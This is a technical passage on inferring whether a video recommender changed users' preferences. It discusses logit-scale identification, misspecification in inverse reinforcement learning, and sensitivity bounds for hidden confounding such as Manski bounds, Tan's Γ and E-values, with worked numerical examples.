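Machine learning researchers usually treat $\beta$ as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of people's answers, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human feedback.

Economists who run choice experiments have argued about this for longer. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, use data from two experiments to show that reported preferences can vary with arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale, and they list published papers that overlooked the problem. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the more radical view that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is only variation in how randomly they choose. On that view, all of a person's preference weights go up or down together.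 Similarly, if exposure had changed only $\beta$, the log-odds for every topic in the video service's logs would grow in the same proportion.

People may also choose more consistently because they have found out what they like. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes this idea, which the economist Charles Plott called preference discovery. A user who always had a taste for sensational coverage but had seldom seen it might click on it more each month without their taste changing.

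*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about a person who is still learning their own tastes, such as which films they enjoy. In one version, the only assumption is that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best, but not how much better it is. For any inference method, there is a learner of this kind for whom the errors in the estimated values never shrink to zero. In the other version, the person follows a logit rule with a known $\beta$, and their beliefs about their own tastes converge on the truth. The observer can then use how often the person picks each option to recover the values of all options, once the total of those values is fixed.

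Both versions assume that people's true preferences stay fixed. An assessor who adopted either would treat every change in behaviour as people discovering what they already preferred, and so would assume an answer to the disputed question of whether their preferences changed.

### When the logit form is wrong

The logit model also assumes that random fluctuations in what a person wants are symmetric. Suppose a user values the sensational clip 1 point more than the sober one on 60 percent of days and 2 points less on the other 40 percent. They pick the sensational clip 60 percent of the time, yet on average they value it 0.2 points less. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell* that choices alone can never rule out such cases. An analyst can't infer anything about preferences from choices without assumptions about the noise, and can reach any conclusion by choosing suitable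 assumptions.

If the assumed link between preferences and choices is wrong, estimated preferences can shift even among users who haven't changed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a logit model to pairwise choices yields the closest logit approximation to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When the approximation is imperfect, the estimates therefore depend on how often each pair appears, and can shift when those frequencies change.

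Suppose that 70 percent of users pick politics over sport, 70 percent pick sport over music, and 70 percent pick music over politics. No set of scores can reproduce this circular pattern. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives all three topics the same score. If the service then stops showing music next to politics, the best fit puts politics 1.69 above music, although users would still choose music over politics 70 percent of the time. The estimated preference for politics has grown only because the slates changed, as they do under a new recommender.

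### How errors pass into inferred preferences

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied how bad such errors can get. They try to infer what a person wants from what the person does, and they express those wants as a reward function that scores outcomes. Their most common model of behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, applies the logit rule to the long-term value of each action.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model of behaviour, people's true behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model, and make the observed actions the most likely ones, while the inferred reward is still far off. Its squared error would exceed half the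 largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

The proof alters behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In the paper's illustration, people with one extreme preference are about a billion times likelier than the model assumes to act within a tiny interval around the observed action. The interval is so narrow that the model is almost right overall, but an action inside it is overwhelming evidence of the extreme preference. Hong and colleagues think such behaviour is unlikely in practice. The proof also doesn't apply directly to the video service, because its users pick from ten clips rather than a continuous range.

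The encouraging result is a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed choice probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the true ones $\pi^*$. The bound requires that a single reward fits the data best and that both sets of probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with $c$ measuring how strongly. Roughly, log-concavity means that if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

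Even when the bound holds, a small divergence can allow a large error. Suppose the user's $\beta$ doubled over the spring, so that $v$ is now 0.549, but the assessor assumes a $\beta$ of 1 and infers 1.099. At the true preference, the assessor's model predicts a 63 percent chance of a sensational pick instead of 75 percent, a divergence of only 0.031. If $v$ must lie between 0 and 1.1, then $c$ is about 0.19 and the bound allows an error of 0.57. The actual error is 0.55, which is most of the apparent shift of 0.693. If the assessor let $\beta$ vary freely instead, no single preference would fit best, and the bound would not apply.

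Hong and colleagues also had ten real people play a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed. As the assumed model of their play came closer to their actual play, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is good evidence that better models of human error help to infer a fixed goal. The experiment did not test whether they help to detect a changing goal.

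Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached more pessimistic conclusions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proved that if the inferred reward only has to rank courses of action correctly, the Boltzmann model can have the wrong $\beta$ but no other error. This is of little use for measuring a shift in preferences. Sensational clips rank first whether $v$ is 0.405 or 1.099, so a ranking would show no change in the user's preference.

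In their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure errors on a scale from 0 to 1 that still ignores the overall strength of preferences. They show that no continuous model of behaviour, including the logit, can guarantee an error below the maximum on this scale if real behaviour deviates from the model even slightly. This is because people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. For example, suppose two users are nearly indifferent, and one picks sensational clips 50.5 percent of the time while the other picks them 49.5 percent of the time. They rank the clips in opposite orders, which counts as the largest possible error. This is less of a problem for an assessor who measures the size of preferences, because the two users' log-odds differ by only 0.04.

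A slightly wrong assumption about how people weigh the future, or about what their actions lead to, can also produce an error of 0.5 or more. The result about weighing the future holds only if actions affect what happens next, as they do on a personalised service. For example, a user who enjoys sensational clips may avoid clicking on one because they don't want a feed full of them. An analyst using a choice model in which each click depends only on how much the user likes that clip would wrongly infer that the user dislikes it.

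Skalse and Abate have two main objections to Hong and colleagues' bound. The squared distance between two rewards can be small even when they rank actions in opposite orders, and real data seldom single out one reward. The first objection matters less to someone assessing preference shifts, because they want to know the size of the change. The second is decisive unless something other than the clicks fixes $\beta$. Skalse and Abate also cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favoring simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's reward and their way of choosing from one dataset.

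Results from experiments on artificial data are mixed. In *Human irrationality* (2021), inference was far worse when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew the type of irrationality. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that estimates on three artificial problems were fairly robust when the assumed noise had the wrong shape or level. However, those problems involved preferences at only one time. An error that does little harm to a single estimate can still distort the difference between two estimates if $\beta$ changes between them.

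*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to the assessor's task, because the learner must infer a hidden state with an imperfect model of how it changes. The paper's bound on the error in the inferred reward has two parts. The first is statistical and roughly halves when the number of human comparisons quadruples. The second comes from errors in the model, and more comparisons do not remove it. With the recommended settings, this second part grows with the square root of the model error, so cutting the model error to a hundredth would shrink it only tenfold.

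### Data that narrows the range

Offering a user the same two clips many times gives a precise estimate of $p$, and so of the product $\beta v$, but not of $\beta$ and $v$ separately. If the user's preference between the clips has stayed the same, any change in the product comes from $\beta$. Suppose the service also tracks choices between two kinds of cooking video, which the election should not affect, and the probability of picking the favourite rises from 0.80 to 0.85. If that preference was stable, $k$ is 1.25, and the shift towards sensational news is 0.47 instead of 0.69. This calculation assumes that users became steadier by the same factor for cooking videos and news, which the service could check with several unrelated pairs.

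Another way to remove $\beta$ is to express one preference in terms of another. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge logit estimates by the ratios of their coefficients, because the absolute scale is not identified. The video service could estimate how many seconds of advertising a user will sit through to see a sensational clip instead of a sober one. This figure is a ratio, so a change in $\beta$ cancels out, but a change in the user's patience with advertising would still affect it.

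Calibration tasks measure $\beta$ directly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a goal and fit $\beta$ to how well their choices serve it. In simulations, five responses to each of four goals were enough for the fitted value to work almost as well as the true one. An assessor could run such tasks before and after exposure to estimate $k$. But Ghosal and colleagues expect consistency to differ between kinds of feedback, so a value from such a task may not hold for idle browsing.

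They also found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it, and advise erring on the low side. An assessor shouldn't follow that advice for the period after exposure, because setting $k$ too low exaggerates a shift towards sensational news, while setting it too high hides the shift.

Surveys can help estimate $k$. Suppose users rate both kinds of coverage in January and June, and the gap between the ratings grows by half. If they use the rating scale in the same way both times, $v$ has risen from 0.405 to 0.608, a shift of 0.20, and $k$ must be about 1.8. Most of the apparent shift would then come from users choosing more consistently. But months of lurid coverage could change what a user means by "7 out of 10", which would make this estimate unreliable.

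The time that people take to choose carries information too, since they tend to decide faster when they value the options very differently. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to recover the direction of a preference without assumptions about the noise. Let $F_x(t)$ be the share of sensational picks that the user makes within $t$ seconds, and $F_y(t)$ the same for sober picks. The user values the sensational clip at least as much if, at every $t$,

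$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, F_x(t)$$

In the earlier example, the user with a fluctuating taste makes the sober picks on days of strong feeling, so those picks would be quick. They would violate the condition, which would give the assessor a reason not to trust the 60 percent.

If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which of two preferences is stronger, whatever the value of $\beta$. The method compares the $(1-p)/p$ percentile of response times for the favoured option. For the user who went from 0.60 to 0.75, this is the 67th percentile in January and the 33rd in June. If the June time is shorter, the preference itself has grown stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare different pairs of options, not one pair at two dates, so applying the method here requires the link between strength of preference and speed to have stayed the same. That would not hold if the app had become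 faster or the user more practised.

Without any of these data, the assessor must set a cap on $k$ by judgment. Comparing users with others who received random recommendations doesn't provide a cap, because the service's recommendations may have made choices steadier. Measurements from similar users can make the cap less arbitrary. If unrelated pairs of clips gave values of $k$ between 0.8 and 1.25 across the service, the shift in the example would lie between 0.47 and 0.97. This would show that the preference grew, but not that it grew by more than 0.5.

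## What can be concluded from one exposure if a hidden cause may be at work?

Even if the video service could measure its users' preferences without error, it would still have to work out whether the recommender had changed them. In an invented example, its records cover 10,000 users, half of whom saw a recommender that promoted a certain topic. Among the 5,000 exposed users, 2,000 (40 percent) moved towards the topic, compared with 1,250 (25 percent) of the 5,000 others. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a sampling error of about ±1.8 points.

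The 15 points measure the recommender's effect only if there is no hidden confounding, an assumption statisticians call *unconfoundedness*. The assumption holds if the service chose the exposed users at random, but not if, for example, election anxiety affected both exposure and preferences.

### Bounds with no assumption about who saw what

The recommender's effect is the share of all users who would move if everyone saw it, minus the share who would move if nobody did. The records give only half of each share. Of the users who saw the recommender, 40 percent moved. Nobody knows how many of the others would have moved if they had seen it, so the figure could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The same reasoning applies to the second share:

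$$\text{everyone sees it: } 0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times [0, 100] = [20,\ 70]$$

$$\text{nobody sees it: } 0.5 \times 25 + 0.5 \times [0, 100] = [12.5,\ 62.5]$$

The effect lies between −42.5 points (if the first share is 20% and the second is 62.5%) and +57.5 points (if they are 70% and 12.5%). Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100 percentage points wide, because each user has exactly one unobserved outcome, and switching it from no to yes changes the effect on that user by 100 points. The range also always includes zero, so the data alone cannot show even the direction of the effect.

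Even these bounds assume that a user's exposure affects only that user. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of such spillovers among the conditions for causal estimates. If exposed users got their friends interested in the topic, the recommender would also have caused part of the 25 percent.

An assessor can narrow the range by assuming that the recommender never moves anyone away from the topic it promotes. This *monotonicity* assumption rules out negative effects, which leaves a range of 0 to +57.5 points. But the assessor can't cite that range as evidence that the recommender did not put people off the topic, because the assumption sets the lower end at zero. Some users may well tire of a topic that a service keeps pushing, which would violate the assumption.

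Assumptions about direction have been wrong before. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, cite a 1990 review that found strong support in observational studies for the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18 percent more lung cancer among the men who took beta carotene, with a confidence interval from 3 to 36 percent. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that people who take vitamins already tend to be healthier and better off.

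The upper end of the range is lower if we assume that the users who saw the recommender were at least as inclined towards the topic as the others, and would have moved at least as often under either condition. Then at most 40 percent of all users would move if everyone saw the recommender, and at least 25 percent would move if nobody saw it, so the effect is at most 15 points. Adding monotonicity gives a range of 0 to 15 points. The election story makes the assumption plausible, but it would fail if the service had aimed the promotion at users who showed little interest in the topic.

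An *instrument*, something that changes people's exposure, is unrelated to how they would respond, and affects the outcome only through exposure, can also narrow the range. For example, the service might switch autoplay on for a random half of its users. Autoplay would qualify only if it had no effect on preferences except by showing people the promoted topic.

*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial in which a random half of the patients are allocated a treatment. Of these, 70 percent take it, as do 30 percent of the other patients. Using the random allocation as an instrument narrows the range of possible effects from 100 points wide to 60, but the range still runs from −11.8 to +48.2. An analyst could get a single number by assuming that nobody would take the treatment only if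 they were not allocated it. In this trial that number is about 42 points, but it applies only to the 40 percent of patients whose treatment depended on the allocation.

### Capping the strength of the hidden cause

Manski's bounds allow for any hidden cause, however strong. They include the case where all the users who were going to take up the topic, and no others, saw the recommender, unless the data contradict it. Zhiqiang Tan's 2006 *marginal sensitivity model* lets the assessor exclude hidden causes above a chosen strength.

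In this model, Γ caps how much knowledge of the hidden factor could change a user's odds of exposure. (Many papers write Λ instead.) Let $\pi$ be the chance of exposure given only what the records show, and $e$ the chance given the hidden factor as well. The model requires that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{e/(1-e)}{\pi/(1-\pi)} \le \Gamma$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 0.5, so the odds are even. With Γ = 1.5, the hidden factor can move a user's chance of exposure no higher than 60 percent and no lower than 40 percent. With Γ = 2, the limits are 67 and 33 percent. The model does not limit how strongly the factor affects preferences.

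To turn this cap into a range, the assessor reweights the exposed users so that they represent everyone. People whose hidden traits made exposure likely are too common among the exposed users and should count for less than one person each. People whose traits made it unlikely should count for more. The correct weight is $\pi/e$. Nobody knows $e$, but the cap on the odds implies a cap on the weight, which Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, writes in a form equivalent to

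$$\pi + \frac{1-\pi}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{e} \;\le\; \pi + \Gamma(1-\pi)$$

The weights must also average 1, because the exposed users have to stand for the whole population, no more and no less.

With Γ = 1.5, each exposed user can count for between 0.83 and 1.25 people. The share who would move if everyone saw the recommender is lowest when the 2,000 exposed users who moved count for 0.83 each. They then represent 33.3 percent of the population instead of 40. The other 3,000 must count for 1.11 each to keep the average at 1, which is within the limits. The share is highest, at 50 percent, when the 2,000 count for 1.25 each. The same calculation for the unexposed users gives a range of 20.8 to 31.3 percent. The lowest possible effect is therefore 33.3 − 31.3, or about 2.1 points using unrounded figures, and the highest is 50 − 20.8 = 29.2 points.

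| Γ | Share moving if everyone saw it (%) | Share moving if nobody saw it (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | +15 |
| 1.5 | 33.3 to 50 | 20.8 to 31.3 | +2.1 to +29.2 |
| 2 | 30 to 55 | 18.8 to 37.5 | −7.5 to +36.3 |
| no limit | 20 to 70 | 12.5 to 62.5 | −42.5 to +57.5 |

The last row reproduces Manski's bounds. The range includes zero at Γ = 2 but not at Γ = 1.5, so the breakdown value for the claim that the recommender had a positive effect lies between them. At that value, the lowest share with the recommender equals the highest share without it:

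$$0.40\left(0.5 + \frac{0.5}{\Gamma}\right) = 0.25\,(0.5 + 0.5\,\Gamma) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Gamma = \frac{0.40}{0.25} = 1.6$$

The claim that the effect exceeds 5 points fails sooner, at Γ = 1.37.

To interpret the breakdown value, suppose that all 3,250 users who moved towards the topic would have done so anyway, perhaps because of the campaign, and that the recommender affected nobody. Of these users, 2,000 saw the recommender and 1,250 did not, so their odds of exposure were 1.6 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for users in general. This means their chance of exposure was 62 percent instead of 50. A hidden factor weaker than this could not have produced the 15 points on its own.

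Judging whether such a hidden factor is likely requires knowledge from outside the dataset. The calculation also covers only a single exposure. Bruns-Smith finds that existing methods produce extremely wide bounds when a hidden factor persists over many decisions.

Tan's model and an instrument can be more informative together than either is alone. In the trial that Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe, the model with Γ = 1.6 in each arm gives a range of −4.7 to +32.1 points. A valid instrument adds the requirement that both arms imply the same shares for the whole population, which narrows the range to +13.1 to +29.3 points. Under that requirement, no value of Γ below 1.375 fits the data, so some hidden confounding must be present.

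These ranges all concern the average effect, which does not show how many people the recommender changed. Suppose there is no hidden confounding, so that 40 percent of users would move with the recommender and 25 percent without it. The 25 percent may have moved either way, with the recommender causing another 15 percent to move. Or the recommender may have stopped all of the 25 percent from moving and caused a different 40 percent to move. The data fit both cases and everything in between. *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Ren, 2025) notes that the distribution of individual effects is only partially identified even when exposure is unconfounded, and derives bounds for it under Tan's model. An assessor who wants to report how many people a system influenced needs those bounds rather than the ones in the table.

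### Sharp bounds, loose bounds and sampling error

Bounds are *sharp* if every value inside them is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Loose bounds also contain the true value, but they include some values that the assessor could have ruled out. In the example, an assessor who forgot that the weights must average 1 would still get the correct range at Γ = 1.5, but at Γ = 2 would get an upper end of 41.3 points instead of 36.3. The 41.3 figure gives the highest weight, 1.5, to each of the 2,000 exposed users who moved. For the weights to average 1, the other 3,000 would then need a weight of 0.67 each, which is below the model's minimum of 0.75.

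Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show that loose bounds can make a sound finding look fragile. If a range includes zero at a low value of Γ, readers may conclude that a weak hidden factor could explain the result, when the bounds were just too wide. In their example, everyone is equally likely to be exposed, and a recorded characteristic helps to predict the outcome. With Γ = 2, the sharp bounds on the average outcome under treatment are about ±0.27 however much the characteristic varies. The bounds from the earlier method of Zhao and colleagues widen without limit as the characteristic varies more, because that method allows for a hidden factor that would give people with high values of the characteristic a two-in-three chance of exposure, even though half of them were exposed in the recorded data.

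The same thing can happen with the 10,000 users. Suppose the service also knows which half of them follow the news closely, and that half of each group saw the recommender. Among the news followers, 70 percent of the exposed users and 45 percent of the unexposed users moved. Among the remaining users, 10 and 5 percent did. The overall shares are still 40 and 25 percent, but with Γ = 2, the sharp range for the average effect is −1.9 to +27.5 points if the assessor uses the split and −7.5 to +36.3 if not. Following the news isn't a confounder here, since it is unrelated to exposure. Recording it still narrows the range because the weights must average 1 within each group, and a user's group strongly predicts whether they moved.

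When many characteristics are recorded, the assessor needs statistical models of exposure and of the outcome, and these can also be wrong. If the model of the outcome's quantiles is poor, Dorn and Guo's method gives a range that is too wide rather than too narrow, which is the safer error. The bounds in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) stay wide enough in large samples if either the model of exposure or the model of the average outcome is correct.

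Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues account for it with a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the original data. For each sample, the assessor computes the lowest and highest effects that Γ allows. A 95 percent interval then runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lowest effects to the 97.5th percentile of the highest. For the 10,000 users at Γ = 1.5, a standard approximation widens the range of 2.1 to 29.2 to about 0.2 to 31, and the breakdown value falls from 1.6 to 1.51. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from possible confounding. With only 100 users, sampling error alone would be about ±18 points, and the interval would include zero even at Γ = 1.

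### The same data on four scales

In published studies, an assessor is likely to see robustness reported as Rosenbaum's Γ, the E-value or the robustness value, as well as Tan's Γ. These measures give different numbers for the same 15-point difference in the example: Tan's Γ is 1.6, Rosenbaum's Γ is 2, the E-value is 2.58 and the robustness value is 15 percent.

The smoking example used Rosenbaum's Γ. *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) explains that this Γ caps the ratio between the odds of exposure of two people with the same recorded characteristics. Tan's Γ compares one person's odds with the average for people with the same recorded characteristics. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) likens Rosenbaum's Γ to the diameter of a set and Tan's to its radius.

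In the no-effect story, the 3,250 users who were going to move anyway had odds of exposure of 1.6. The other 6,750 had odds of 3,000 to 3,750, or 0.8. The ratio between the two groups' odds is 2, which is the breakdown value on Rosenbaum's scale. The hidden factor in the earlier election example has a Rosenbaum ratio of 16 but a value of only 4 on Tan's scale, which compares the anxious users' odds of 4 with the overall odds of 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap between the scales is never wider than in this example, where one value is the square of the other. A hidden factor within √Γ on Tan's scale is always within Γ on Rosenbaum's, and one within Γ on Rosenbaum's is also within Γ on Tan's if it fits the observed data.

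The study's design usually determines whether to use Rosenbaum's method or Tan's model. Rosenbaum's method suits matched pairs and typically tests whether the exposure could have had no effect on anyone. To get a confidence interval for the size of the effect, it usually has to assume that the effect is the same for everyone, which would be hard to defend for a recommender. Tan's model doesn't need this assumption and uses weights instead of pairs.

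The *E-value* limits how strongly the hidden factor is linked to the outcome as well as to exposure. It is the smallest risk ratio that a factor would need to have with both of them to explain away the whole result. Here, the exposed users were 1.6 times as likely to move as the others. Suppose that a factor has a risk ratio of $a$ with exposure and $b$ with the outcome. If the recommender has no effect, such a factor can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most $ab/(a+b-1)$. Setting $a$ and $b$ equal and solving for an apparent ratio of RR yields the formula in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*:

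$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.6 + \sqrt{1.6 \times 0.6} = 2.58$$

The two links need not be equally strong; risk ratios of 2 and 4 would also be enough. If the link with the outcome is unlimited, the link with exposure need only be a risk ratio of 1.6, the condition Cornfield and colleagues applied to smoking. Tan's breakdown value is also 1.6 here because his model places no limit on the link with the outcome.

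Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed the *robustness value* for linear regression. It uses shares of variation instead of risk ratios. Let $R_D^2$ be the share of the variation in exposure that the hidden factor explains, beyond what the records already explain, and $R_Y^2$ the corresponding share for the outcome. The error in the estimated effect is then at most

$$S\,\sqrt{R_Y^2 \cdot \frac{R_D^2}{1-R_D^2}}$$

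where $S$ can be calculated from the data and is 0.925 here. The robustness value is the figure at which both shares, if equal, could account for the whole effect. For the 10,000 users this is 15 percent, which matches the 15-point effect only by coincidence. The hidden factor in the no-effect story explains all of the variation in the outcome, and it therefore needs to explain only 2.6 percent of the variation in exposure.

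Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues extended this approach to machine learning methods that do not assume a linear relationship. Bach and colleagues applied it to a simulated version of a problem at Booking.com. The company wanted to know whether adding a product such as a taxi to a hotel booking makes customers come back more often. Loyal customers may do both, and an experiment would have meant forcing products on people who did not want them. Because this question concerns only the customers who bought the extra product, $R_D^2$ is the share of the average odds of exposure, rather than of the variation in exposure, that the hidden factor accounts for. Two robustness values may therefore be limits on different quantities.

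| Measure | What it limits | Value needed to explain away the 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's Γ | A user's odds of exposure relative to the average for similar users | 1.6 |
| Rosenbaum's Γ | A user's odds of exposure relative to those of any similar user | 2 |
| E-value | Risk ratios of the hidden factor with exposure and outcome, taken as equal | 2.58 |
| Robustness value | Shares of variation in exposure and outcome explained by the factor, taken as equal | 15% |

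Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen warn that such measures can't in general be translated into a common scale. A study with an E-value of 2.5 may therefore be less robust than one with a Γ of 1.6. Reporting all four measures also doesn't give four independent confirmations, because they are all calculated from the same four counts of users. Masten and colleagues make the same point about mathematically related checks in general.

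### How much an E-value tells the reader

The E-value is popular because it takes seconds to calculate. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, for instance, sets out a plan to report it for every association between an exposure in one wave of the survey and an outcome in the next. Most objections to the E-value also stem from its simplicity.

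The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so two studies with a ratio of 1.6 both get an E-value of 2.58, even if one adjusted for thirty characteristics and the other for none. Readers can't tell from this number alone whether a strong enough hidden factor is likely to exist, and they may mistake it for a measure of the study's quality. The commentary *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* accepts that people misuse the measure. It asks researchers to discuss which specific confounders might be missing, and to compare the E-value with the known effects of those confounders or of the characteristics they did measure. This is a reasonable defence of the E-value as the start of an argument, but it gives up the claim that the number is informative by itself.

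In *Real Effect or Bias?*, Faries, Gao and colleagues (2023) simulated a study of 1,000 fibromyalgia patients in which opioids had no effect on pain but a hidden factor influenced both opioid use and pain. A standard regression nevertheless found that opioids reduced pain by 0.30 points, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. The E-value was 1.7. Before the analysis, they had looked for a benchmark in a simulated patient registry, where pain at the start had a risk ratio of 3.1 with later pain. Hidden factors that strong could easily have overturned the result, so comparing the E-value with the benchmark gave good reason to doubt it.

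An E-value for the estimate alone also doesn't account for sampling error, so the commentary recommends calculating a second one for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. In the fibromyalgia study, the E-value is 1.7 for the estimate and 1.2 for that end of the interval. The difference is smaller for the 10,000 users, with values of 2.58 and 2.38.

Another objection is that real hidden factors seldom have equally strong links with exposure and outcome. Election anxiety might have a risk ratio of only 1.7 with exposure but 20 with taking up the topic. It could then produce an apparent risk ratio of 1.64, enough to explain away the result, even though 1.7 is far below the E-value of 2.58. Faries and colleagues recommend contour plots, which show every combination of the two links that would change the conclusion. The plots avoid this problem but lack the convenience of a single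 number, which made the E-value attractive.

The E-value can also be too pessimistic. A factor with risk ratios of exactly 2.58 would explain away the result only if every exposed user had it. If 60 percent of them did, the risk ratios would need to be about 3.1. Masten and colleagues note that the bounds behind the measure are not sharp, and that Arvid Sjölander derived sharp ones in 2024. For an assessor, this excess caution is less worrying than overlooking a plausible confounder because of the E-value.

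Results that are not risk ratios need to be converted to risk ratios before calculating the E-value, and the conversion can change the answer. Many studies of yes-or-no outcomes report an odds ratio, which is 2 for the 10,000 users. When the outcome is common, the *Methodological Tutorial Series* advises taking the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. That gives a risk ratio of 1.41 instead of the true 1.6, and an E-value of 2.18 instead of 2.58. Using the odds ratio without converting it would give an E-value of 3.41.

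### Can a long viewing history reveal the hidden cause?

A recommender's logs record which of thousands of items each user saw, not just one exposure, and the pattern may reveal the hidden cause. If anxious users view debates, polls and protest footage, an analyst might recognise them from this pattern without asking about their anxiety.

*The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in the *deconfounder*, the method mentioned earlier. It first fits a model to the record of who watched which films, representing each user by a few numbers. These are chosen so that, given the numbers, knowing that a user watched one film doesn't help predict whether they watched another. A second model then predicts ratings, adjusting for the numbers as a substitute for the hidden confounder. In one of the paper's examples, a viewer who watches mostly westerns has rated two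 Korean dramas highly, although such films are hard to find where she lives. The method gives those two ratings extra weight because she was unlikely to come across the films.

Wang and colleagues report that this improved recommendations on simulated and real data. The dispute is over whether it also recovers causal effects. D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, argues that in general it doesn't, because the analyst has to use the same exposures both to measure the hidden factor and as the treatments whose effects are to be estimated.

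An example from *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* shows the difficulty. Suppose that half of all users are anxious, and that the viewing model has worked this out correctly. Among users with one particular viewing history, 20 percent are anxious and 60 percent like a certain clip. How many of all users would like it if they had that history? The answer depends on who the 60 percent are. If they include none of the anxious users, then 75 percent of the calm ones like the clip, and the share for the whole population is 37.5 percent. If they include all of the anxious users, then half of the calm ones like it, and the share is 75 percent. The data fit both cases, and more users with the same history would not help. (The paper prints a range of 33 to 78 percent, which is the result if 10 percent of these users are anxious, not 20.)

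The problem would disappear if the viewing history revealed exactly who was anxious, but another would arise. If only anxious users have a certain history, the comparison lacks data on how calm users with that history would respond.

Wang and colleagues reply in a footnote that their method relies on a theorem whose assumptions differ from those of D'Amour's counterexamples. The theorem divides the exposures into two sets, one whose effects are of interest and another that reveals the hidden confounder. D'Amour accepts the result but points out that the second set must determine the confounder completely, while users with the same value of the confounder must still differ in their exposure to the first set. If both conditions hold, the analyst could adjust for the second set of exposures directly. Every confounder must also affect more than one exposure, because something that led people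 to a single clip, such as a friend's message, could not be detected from the rest of their history.

Stronger assumptions about the form of the model, such as that the effects of the hidden factor and the exposures add up, can produce a single answer. D'Amour considers this risky because the data cannot test the part of the assumption that determines the answer. As the sample grows, the model's margin of error shrinks towards zero around one value, even though other models that fit equally well would give different values.

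The same objection applies to the learned preference models discussed earlier. If something unrecorded influenced both the slates and the clicks, a model could reconstruct a user's preferences accurately and still estimate the shift incorrectly.

Later researchers have mostly agreed with D'Amour about point estimates. Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2022), in *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, cite further counterexamples by Elizabeth Ogburn and colleagues, and an argument by Justin Grimmer and colleagues that the deconfounder can't consistently beat ordinary regression, even under strict assumptions. But Zheng and colleagues think the viewing model can still be useful. If it correctly describes how the hidden factor relates to the exposures, only the factor's link with the outcome remains unknown. They prove that, under one convenient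 assumption about the form of that link, effects that could otherwise be any size must lie within finite bounds. A long history can therefore narrow the range of possible effects, but usually not to a single number.

To get a single number, the analyst needs a different kind of information. *Debiasing Recommendation* uses a *proxy variable*, a recorded trait that the hidden factor influences. In its example, the prices of a shopper's recent purchases stand in for socio-economic status. The video service might use subscriptions to political newsletters as a proxy for interest in the election. This works only if the newsletters don't change what people want to watch, and the service would have to argue that from what it knows about the newsletters.

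## What happens to the bounds when influence builds up over many interactions?

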